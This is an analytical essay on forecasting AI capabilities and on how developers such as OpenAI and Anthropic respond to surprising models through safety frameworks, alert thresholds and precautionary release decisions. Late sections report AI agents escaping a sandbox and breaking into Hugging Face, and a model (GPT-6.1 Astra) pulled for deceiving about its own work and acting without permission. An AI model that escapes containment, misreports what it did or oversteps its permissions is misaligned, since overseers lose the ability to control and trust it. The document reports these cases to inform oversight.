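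Errors in the benchmarks make the close forecasts a weaker guide to models' ability than they seem. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because he put the error rate at 5–10%, but OpenAI's later audit implied that an honest model could score at most about 84%. The respondents may therefore have predicted coding ability correctly even though their score forecast was too high. On FrontierMath, every model's score rose when Epoch corrected its answer keys in 2026, so the 40.7% score, which respondents had forecast almost exactly at 40%, understated what models could do.

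Forecasters' worst miss was on revenue. The survey was partly to blame, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, when it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

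Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-range forecasts than those who expected them later. This is evidence against inferring anyone's long-range view from their short-range accuracy. Two forecasters can expect human-level machines by the same date even if one expects slow progress on benchmarks and the other expects fast progress but thinks benchmarks mean little.

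The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median probability was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts in biology. But the question was about what a company would declare. Two other studies tested what biologists and novices can expect from these models, and their results were surprising in opposite directions.

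### A virology test that AI passed early

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028. The researchers then asked how each of thirteen possible AI capabilities would change the estimate. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI managed this by early 2026.

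In the survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match top virologists on a test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with the non-profit SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

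An expert who estimates 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds can give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If she learns that the condition holds, she should raise her overall estimate fivefold, to about 1.5%, unless she decides that her conditional estimate was wrong. That decision is sometimes reasonable, as the next study suggests, but it should count as a separate change of mind that needs its own reason.

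### A laboratory trial that AI did not pass

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners carry out real experiments (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory and safety training but no instructions on method, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

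The main measure was how many participants finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. Five of the 76 without AI finished all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with it (5.2%).

Before the results came in, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the medians. The last column is calculated from those medians.

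| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Volunteers who dropped out counted as failures, but excluding them raises the observed success rate only to about 6%.

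The trial's results were still consistent with how much the forecasters had expected AI to help. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their forecast of 2.3. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true doubling. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62). The virologists, whose forecasts of the success rates were the worst, had come closest to this ratio. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than expertise for such predictions, though they caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy.

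Partial results also favoured AI, with the AI group having the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. As with the simulated cyberattacks, counting only finished attempts misses most of the progress. DNA assembly went worse because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think that AI helped them less, while the other group became more confident that it would have helped.

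Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and one another's predictions, then gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most forecasters also lowered their predictions for a repeat of the trial, to a median of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

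The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions allow a rough check on whether they revised enough. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a 2026 trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. On that scale, someone who had expected 27% and then saw 5% should have cut their estimate by more than half, but the median fell by a third. The smaller cut is defensible because a trial of 2025 models is weaker evidence about 2028 than a trial of 2026 models would be. Someone who had expected novices to fail can also be right to keep their old estimate, as eight of the 15 people who predicted the trial best did.

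The median of 0.3% before the trial is harder to explain. The earlier group of experts had given the same figure before anyone knew o3's score on the virology test, and had said that such a score would raise their estimate to 1.5%. The second group were different people, but their question covered a wider range of outbreaks, including any that caused $1 trillion in damage, so their figure should if anything have been higher. Perhaps they had not heard about o3's score, or thought that a written test was weak evidence about work in real laboratories, in which case the trial supported their view.

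### The standard for a good revision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a standard for judging such changes in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that each time a company released a better model, many people who had not worried about AI became much more worried, himself included. If they had expected better models all along, they should have worried earlier.

The standard is that your present belief must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each is. Carlsmith's example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose you give an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of a catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today must be

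0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A forecaster who says 18% today but would jump to 50% on seeing the model has made a mistake she could correct now. Carlsmith found this mistake in his own forecasts. In an earlier report, he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that once he saw such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that.

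The rule constrains the average of your future beliefs, but you can still predict which way they will probably move. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point.

So a person can be right to expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign a mile downstream. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and then your risk will rise to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably safe, is in a similar position. Each advance makes her more confident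 that advanced AI is coming without showing her how dangerous it will be.

There is a limit to how far a forecaster should expect her estimate to rise. Suppose you give something a probability p and think there is a chance q that you will later give it x times that probability. Your expected future probability is then at least q × x × p, and this can't exceed p, so q can be at most 1/x. If you put a catastrophe at 1%, you should think it less than 10% likely that you will ever put it at more than 10%. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that the rule also limits swings back and forth. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times should have thought beforehand that this had less than a 0.5% chance of happening.

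### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano published the terms as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and asked Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he had one, so that Yudkowsky could earn more credit. Yudkowsky didn't name one, and Christiano settled on 16% as Yudkowsky's forecast.

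Yudkowsky's forecast gave AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal, and Christiano's gave it 8%. AI succeeded, the prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed. The likelihood ratio was therefore 2, or one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Had AI failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. An observer who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds, if their forecasts were her only evidence.

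The superforecasters of 2022 would lose more by the same method. They gave the medal a 2.3% chance, which makes it 5.4 bits of surprise, compared with 3.6 for Christiano, 3.5 for the tournament's experts and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. This one question therefore favors the tournament's experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. None of these forecasters did well, since even Yudkowsky thought the medal was five times as likely not to happen as to happen.

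One reader of the bet thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and proposed a factor of 1.05. Each man had thought about the olympiad for only a few hours, so the result tested their guesses about a contest more than their theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling to a footnote. For example, if Yudkowsky's theory, worked through carefully, would have implied 12% and Christiano's 10%, then regardless of the probabilities the two men stated, the medal favours Yudkowsky's theory by only 1.2 to 1.

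Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Carlsmith's standard then fixes what he should have done if no medal came:

(25% − 0.08 × 40%) / 0.92 ≈ 23.7%

So the planned revision was coherent as long as four years without a medal would have lowered his probability by a little over one percentage point. Few forecasters say beforehand how they would revise, and when they don't, an outsider can hardly tell a proper revision from an improvised one.

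### What repeated misses prove

The tournament, virology and revenue forecasts all missed in the same direction, and so did two forecasts by a later panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has run this panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. Late that year, it asked for the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

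That miss is real but less dramatic than it looks. The test set had 15 problems, as a reader noted, so 33% means five solved, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total that models had solved collectively.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from such a run that forecasters are biased and that everyone should add a few years of progress to the forecasts.

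When forecasters predict arrival dates, the milestones that arrive early are observed first. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030. By 2026 a few will have arrived, all earlier than her median, and nobody can yet tell which will be late. Judged on those results alone, her forecasts will look too slow. The virology forecast and the 2030 half of the programming forecast have this problem. The 2022 tournament is better evidence, because its questions had fixed dates and would have exposed errors in both directions.

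The other is that a forecaster who learns properly from the evidence can still miss repeatedly. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that this happens whenever the thing being predicted has a slow-moving component, and said that economists had found the same pattern in forecasts of interest rates. Suppose a forecaster believes, on good evidence, that time horizons double every seven months, and the doubling time then falls to four months. With a typical scatter of half a doubling, the earlier calculation for a jump and a faster trend implies that she needs about 14 months of new models to notice. Until then, her forecasts for a year ahead will keep being too low by a factor of about 2.4.

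This defence no longer holds once the evidence has been public for long enough. In April 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from a starting level of 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam gives 4 hours.) Nearly all the growth that the experts expected in eight months had happened in under three weeks.

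Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in that time implies a doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from the longer record. By January 2026, METR had published a much faster rate for the period since 2024, and a doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. Some panellists may have expected progress to slow, or expected METR to run out of long tasks and be unable to report a higher number. But if most of them were using the old rate, they revised too little, even though the newer rate was public.

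The misses are even weaker evidence about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions that had resolved and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

### How far forecasters have moved

The panel forecast twice, in summer 2025 and nine months later, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

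| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters had started lower and moved twice as far, which halved the gap between them and the experts. This fits the tournament, where the superforecasters had been the more surprised group. The averages hide movement in both directions, with 15% of participants rising by more than a point and 11% falling by more than a point. The news pointed clearly upward, so it should not have led 11% of participants to lower their forecasts. Some of them may have had other reasons, but some of this is probably noise from asking people for a number twice.

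We can't tell from the size of the revision whether the forecasts changed enough, because nobody knows what AI will have done by 2040. Individual forecasters who explain their reasoning are easier to judge.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

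Treated as a bell curve in doublings, her January forecast gave about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Within weeks she had raised this to at least 50%. By the 1/x rule, a coherent forecaster should expect such a fiftyfold increase at most one time in fifty. She may have been unlucky, but her January range was probably too narrow. The new figure is plausible, though, since a doubling every three and a half months from 12 hours in February gives about 100 hours by the end of December. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so she also relied on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

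She did not change her estimate for a more distant event. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within the year. Other forecasters told her that this was high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right.

A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, revised his forecast on the same question. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. He updated only slightly when Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded his expectations, because some models are bound to be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 exceeded them again, he updated much more.

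The arithmetic supports this pattern. Going from 15% to 30% requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Two surprises that were each 1.55 times as probable under fast progress would be enough, with the first taking him to about 21% and the second to 30%. This assumes the surprises were independent, but two Claude models released within months of each other share makers and much of their training. He also cited other evidence, including his own experiments in which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on software projects whose results were easy to check.

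He also identified a specific error. He had expected time horizons on such easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the factor at around 20. A correction like this is more useful than a general resolution to expect more, because it shows where to expect more. He still thinks models improve much more slowly at judgement than at checkable work.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to new models and partly to METR's revised method for calculating horizons. The revised method is a change in measurement rather than in AI capability, though it can still correct an old mistake. A shift of well over a year in one quarter does not by itself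 show poor forecasting. But if he came to expect a similar shift every quarter, he should include all of those shifts in his current forecast.

### How people revise when a machine disagrees

People usually aren't told how reliable a surprising source is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the advice). In their experiment, 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an "AI Assistant" judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. Half the participants were told that the assistant was right for 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under. The rest were told nothing about its accuracy, and revised in much the same way.

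People hardly changed a confident belief when the assistant confirmed it, but when it contradicted them, how much they changed their minds depended on how sure they had been. The last column shows what Bayes' rule gives using the assistant's stated accuracy and assuming its errors are unrelated to the participants' errors.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
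|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure revised their beliefs about a third or a quarter as much as they should have, while people who were nearly certain revised theirs far too much. A sceptic who is sure that a machine can't do something may therefore overreact to one demonstration, while an undecided person, who has the most reason to learn from it, may underreact.

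But the large swings may be more reasonable than they look, because the rule takes the first estimate at face value. Participants' first estimates fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, though they often reported near-certainty. If people who say 2.5% are wrong 15% of the time, the rule gives 33%, almost exactly where they ended up. On that reading, the advice made them notice their overconfidence, and the superforecasters who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance had the same reason to revise a lot.

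Across all 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants revised too little. Their revisions raised accuracy from 62% to 66%, while the assistant alone was right 76% of the time and was more accurate than 91% of participants were after revising.

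## What do developers and evaluators do before and after a surprise?

A company that builds a surprisingly capable model has to decide within weeks whether to keep training it, let its own staff use it, and sell it, while forecasters can wait a year for more models before deciding what the surprise meant. Most leading developers have therefore written safety frameworks in advance. These define levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

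### Forecasts written down before the test

People who have seen a result tend to remember having expected it. A developer that wants to know whether a score surprised it therefore has to record a forecast before seeing the score, ideally as a range with a probability. It also has to record what it will do if the score falls outside that range.

A series of such forecasts also shows how far the developer can trust its own judgement. Suppose a team gives a 90% range for each of 20 tests, and six scores land above their ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the tests independent, six or more scores would fall outside them only about 1% of the time. The team should widen its ranges, shift them upwards, and put less trust in its assurance that the next model will stay below a threshold.

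The EU Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to justify the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy asked for a shorter-term, informal forecast of whether further training and better elicitation would raise a model's results before the next full round of tests.

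Neither rule requires a predicted score on a named test. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview does not make clear whether Anthropic foresaw how good the model would be at hacking, and such a prediction would have settled the question.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it reported that it had met the target by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders can check the date, but OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and worked towards the goal, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than an accurate forecast about somebody else's model would be.

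### Repeated tests and safety margins

Developers test a model more than once because a dangerous ability can appear partway through training, and because staff may use the model for months before the public does. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points during training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. It used that version in parts of its assessment of catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request.

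A test result can still be too low, and the model may improve before the next test. A developer allows for both by setting an alert level below the threshold itself:

alert level = threshold ÷ (growth before the next test × gain from better elicitation)

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 8 hours, and horizons double every four months. The developer knows that its testers may have missed some of the model's ability. AISI found that raising the token cap alone lengthened its horizon estimates six- or sevenfold, so the right-hand column is not an extreme case.

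| Time between tests | Alert level if better elicitation could double the horizon | Alert level if it could multiply the horizon by six |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Six months | 1.4 hours | 28 minutes |

A developer that tests rarely and elicits capabilities poorly has to react at 28 minutes, a level that many harmless models would exceed. Better elicitation helps more than monthly testing, because it removes a sixfold uncertainty, while monthly testing removes a 2.4-fold one.

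Early frameworks expressed safety margins in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase and a margin of about sixfold. Effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of about 1.5 to cover every mistake in the tests. The margin is less exact than it looks because the company can count its chips but has to estimate the gains from better algorithms.

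Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold, which should go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next tests are due. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says that tests should approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model. It applies to every major release, and to minor updates if the model's ability increases unexpectedly. The EU Code calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which a developer can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools the model can use. It also requires a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, improvements after the test and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Because the margin must reflect past accuracy, developers have a practical reason to keep the forecasting record described above.

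Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company says that if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. That trigger depends on the company's judgement. A trigger based on a fixed multiple of compute is easier for outsiders to check, but it would miss a model that became much more capable with little extra compute.

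In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added checks during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to escape. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argues that nobody should continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) without structured safety documents. Ideally these would amount to "safety cases", the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies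 use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new abilities at each level of capability make a rigorous argument hard to write.

### Searching for abilities nobody has listed

The EU Code asks developers to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent abilities. People usually do this testing by trying whatever occurs to them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used a language model instead. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and the same model can fill both roles.

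The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It checks its proposal for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty based on how well the subject does. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. A program marks the tasks with one right answer, and GPT-4o marks the others. The system records consistent success in the archive as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

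With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including logic puzzles, code, legal texts and poetry. Each task cost about $0.10 to create, so the whole search cost a few hundred dollars at most. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o's marking mostly agreed with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is 1 only if the judge accepts every answer that people accept and no others.)

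The search found failures that a human tester might never have looked for. When asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. But it solved a new version of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues, which Lu and colleagues had not expected.

Some of the successes need checking, though. In one example of "surprisingly good" spatial reasoning, the model had to name a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view shows a shape 7 units tall and the side view one 5 units tall, so no such object exists. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total. An automated search can therefore produce artefacts. Lu and colleagues found that the automated judge was slightly too generous and agreed with people less often on very hard tasks, where dangerous surprises are most likely.

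The scientist is also limited to the ideas it can generate, and if it is the same model as the subject, the two have the same blind spots. The subject answers in text, so this search would probably have missed an attack on a computer network, which takes tools and hours of work. The method is best at covering many ordinary cases with little effort, which leaves human testers more time for the rest.

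Letting a few employees use a model is another kind of open-ended search that can find what planned tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build tests that would catch them next time, but it had found them only by exposing its own systems to the model.

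### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer can apply the safeguards anyway as a precaution, rather than release the model without them while waiting for proof.

Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm to expect if it does and nobody acts, and C the cost of the precaution. Acting is worthwhile when

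p × H > C, or p > C / H

If a miss would cost 50 times as much as the precaution, the developer should act whenever p is above 2%.

In the first worked example, an outsider gave a 10% chance that a model had the capability, and the model then failed one competent test. Her probability fell to 2.3%, still above 2%. A second, independent failure would lower it to 0.5%, and she could stop worrying. With the poor prompting from the same example, she would need four failures before she could stop worrying. A developer that elicits badly therefore has to keep precautions in place longer, which is a good incentive to test properly, provided that it is honest about how weak its tests are. Repeating a test with the same flawed prompt doesn't provide independent evidence.

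If the precaution would prevent only half of the harm, the bar rises to 4%. The figure of 50 for H is also a guess. If H is 10, the bar is 10%, and if H is 1,000, it is 0.1%, which the outsider could reach only after four competent attempts had failed in a row. People who disagree about whether a company overreacted may agree about the model but disagree about H.

A company also pays for most of its own precaution, while the public suffers most of the harm. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm, it would wait to take precautions until p reached 20%, ten times the right level. This is the strongest reason to have rules like the EU Code rather than leave thresholds to companies.

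Anthropic took such a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, as it had done for every earlier model.

### OpenAI's path from ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates its own computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had given this change a 30% chance. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

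OpenAI's classification was reasonable at a 2% bar, even if the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had to decide before anyone had run the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. That trial found that AI gave novices no clear advantage, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. A month later, the company extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Wrongly blocked requests could then affect many more people, including those with no interest in hacking.

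In August 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. No earlier model had raised that possibility. OpenAI collected more evidence, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on its own. OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full cyber abilities and released it more widely with restrictions.

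The August warning was a weaker step than the earlier classifications because OpenAI did not immediately treat Astra as Critical. This may be because a mistaken Critical classification would be so disruptive. The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, a much larger burden than adding a filter to a chatbot. That burden raises C, which justifies a higher bar under the rule above. But an attack across many well-protected systems would be more harmful than anything a High model could do, and this higher H lowers the bar again.

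Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework after Astra came near the critical threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. A company that rewrites its rules while a model is approaching their limits may be learning from experience or making the rules easier to satisfy, and outsiders can tell which only by comparing the old and new texts.

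OpenAI has also held back a model for its behaviour, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. A capability threshold cannot detect problems like these, because GPT-6.1 Astra could have been more dangerous to use than its predecessor without being more capable.

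### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

According to a footnote in the card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy's review covered both familiar and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from all of these remained low, but it judged the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models and was less confident than ever about automated research.

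Anthropic's formal review was not built to stop the ability that most surprised the company, so the company had to rely on its judgement. The EU Code, by contrast, requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyber offence, and OpenAI's framework tracks it. One can credit Anthropic for acting without being obliged to, but a less cautious competitor with the same policy could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

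The restriction gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. How much time they had depended on how quickly rivals caught up, and GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos in AISI's tests within weeks. If a comparable model reaches attackers anyway, withholding this one prevents less harm, so the case for withholding it is weaker. Letting partners begin repairs a few weeks earlier still has some value.

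### False alarms and the charge of publicity

OpenAI first withheld a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company initially published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and released the larger ones over the next nine months. It said at the time that it wasn't sure this was the right decision. When it released the full 1.5-billion-parameter version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

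By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay protected the public for about six months at most, from a model that now seems harmless. It also made researchers wait to study the full version. This doesn't prove the decision was wrong, since nobody in February 2019 had experience with such a model. Staged release also let OpenAI look for misuse of the smaller versions before publishing the next one, and stop if it found any.

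A developer that follows the 2% rule should expect many false alarms. If one alarm in ten is real, the developer loses 10 units on ten precautions and prevents one harm of 50. The precautions are worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 50 is real, so a few false alarms don't show that the rule is wrong. But people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real one. If only half the people who should respond to a warning still do, the warning prevents half as much harm, and each new alarm needs a 4% chance of being real to be worth raising.

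Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the work. A company that says its product is too powerful to sell is also advertising itself. Anthropic had an extra motive to make such a claim in 2026, because it sold shares to the public later that year.

A company's warning about its own model is weak evidence of danger when taken alone. Suppose a company with a dangerous model issues a warning 90% of the time, and a company with a capable but safe model does so 30% of the time, to get attention. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise her estimate to only 25%. If an independent laboratory then tests the model and gets a result that is 20 times as likely if the model is dangerous, her estimate should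 rise to 87%.

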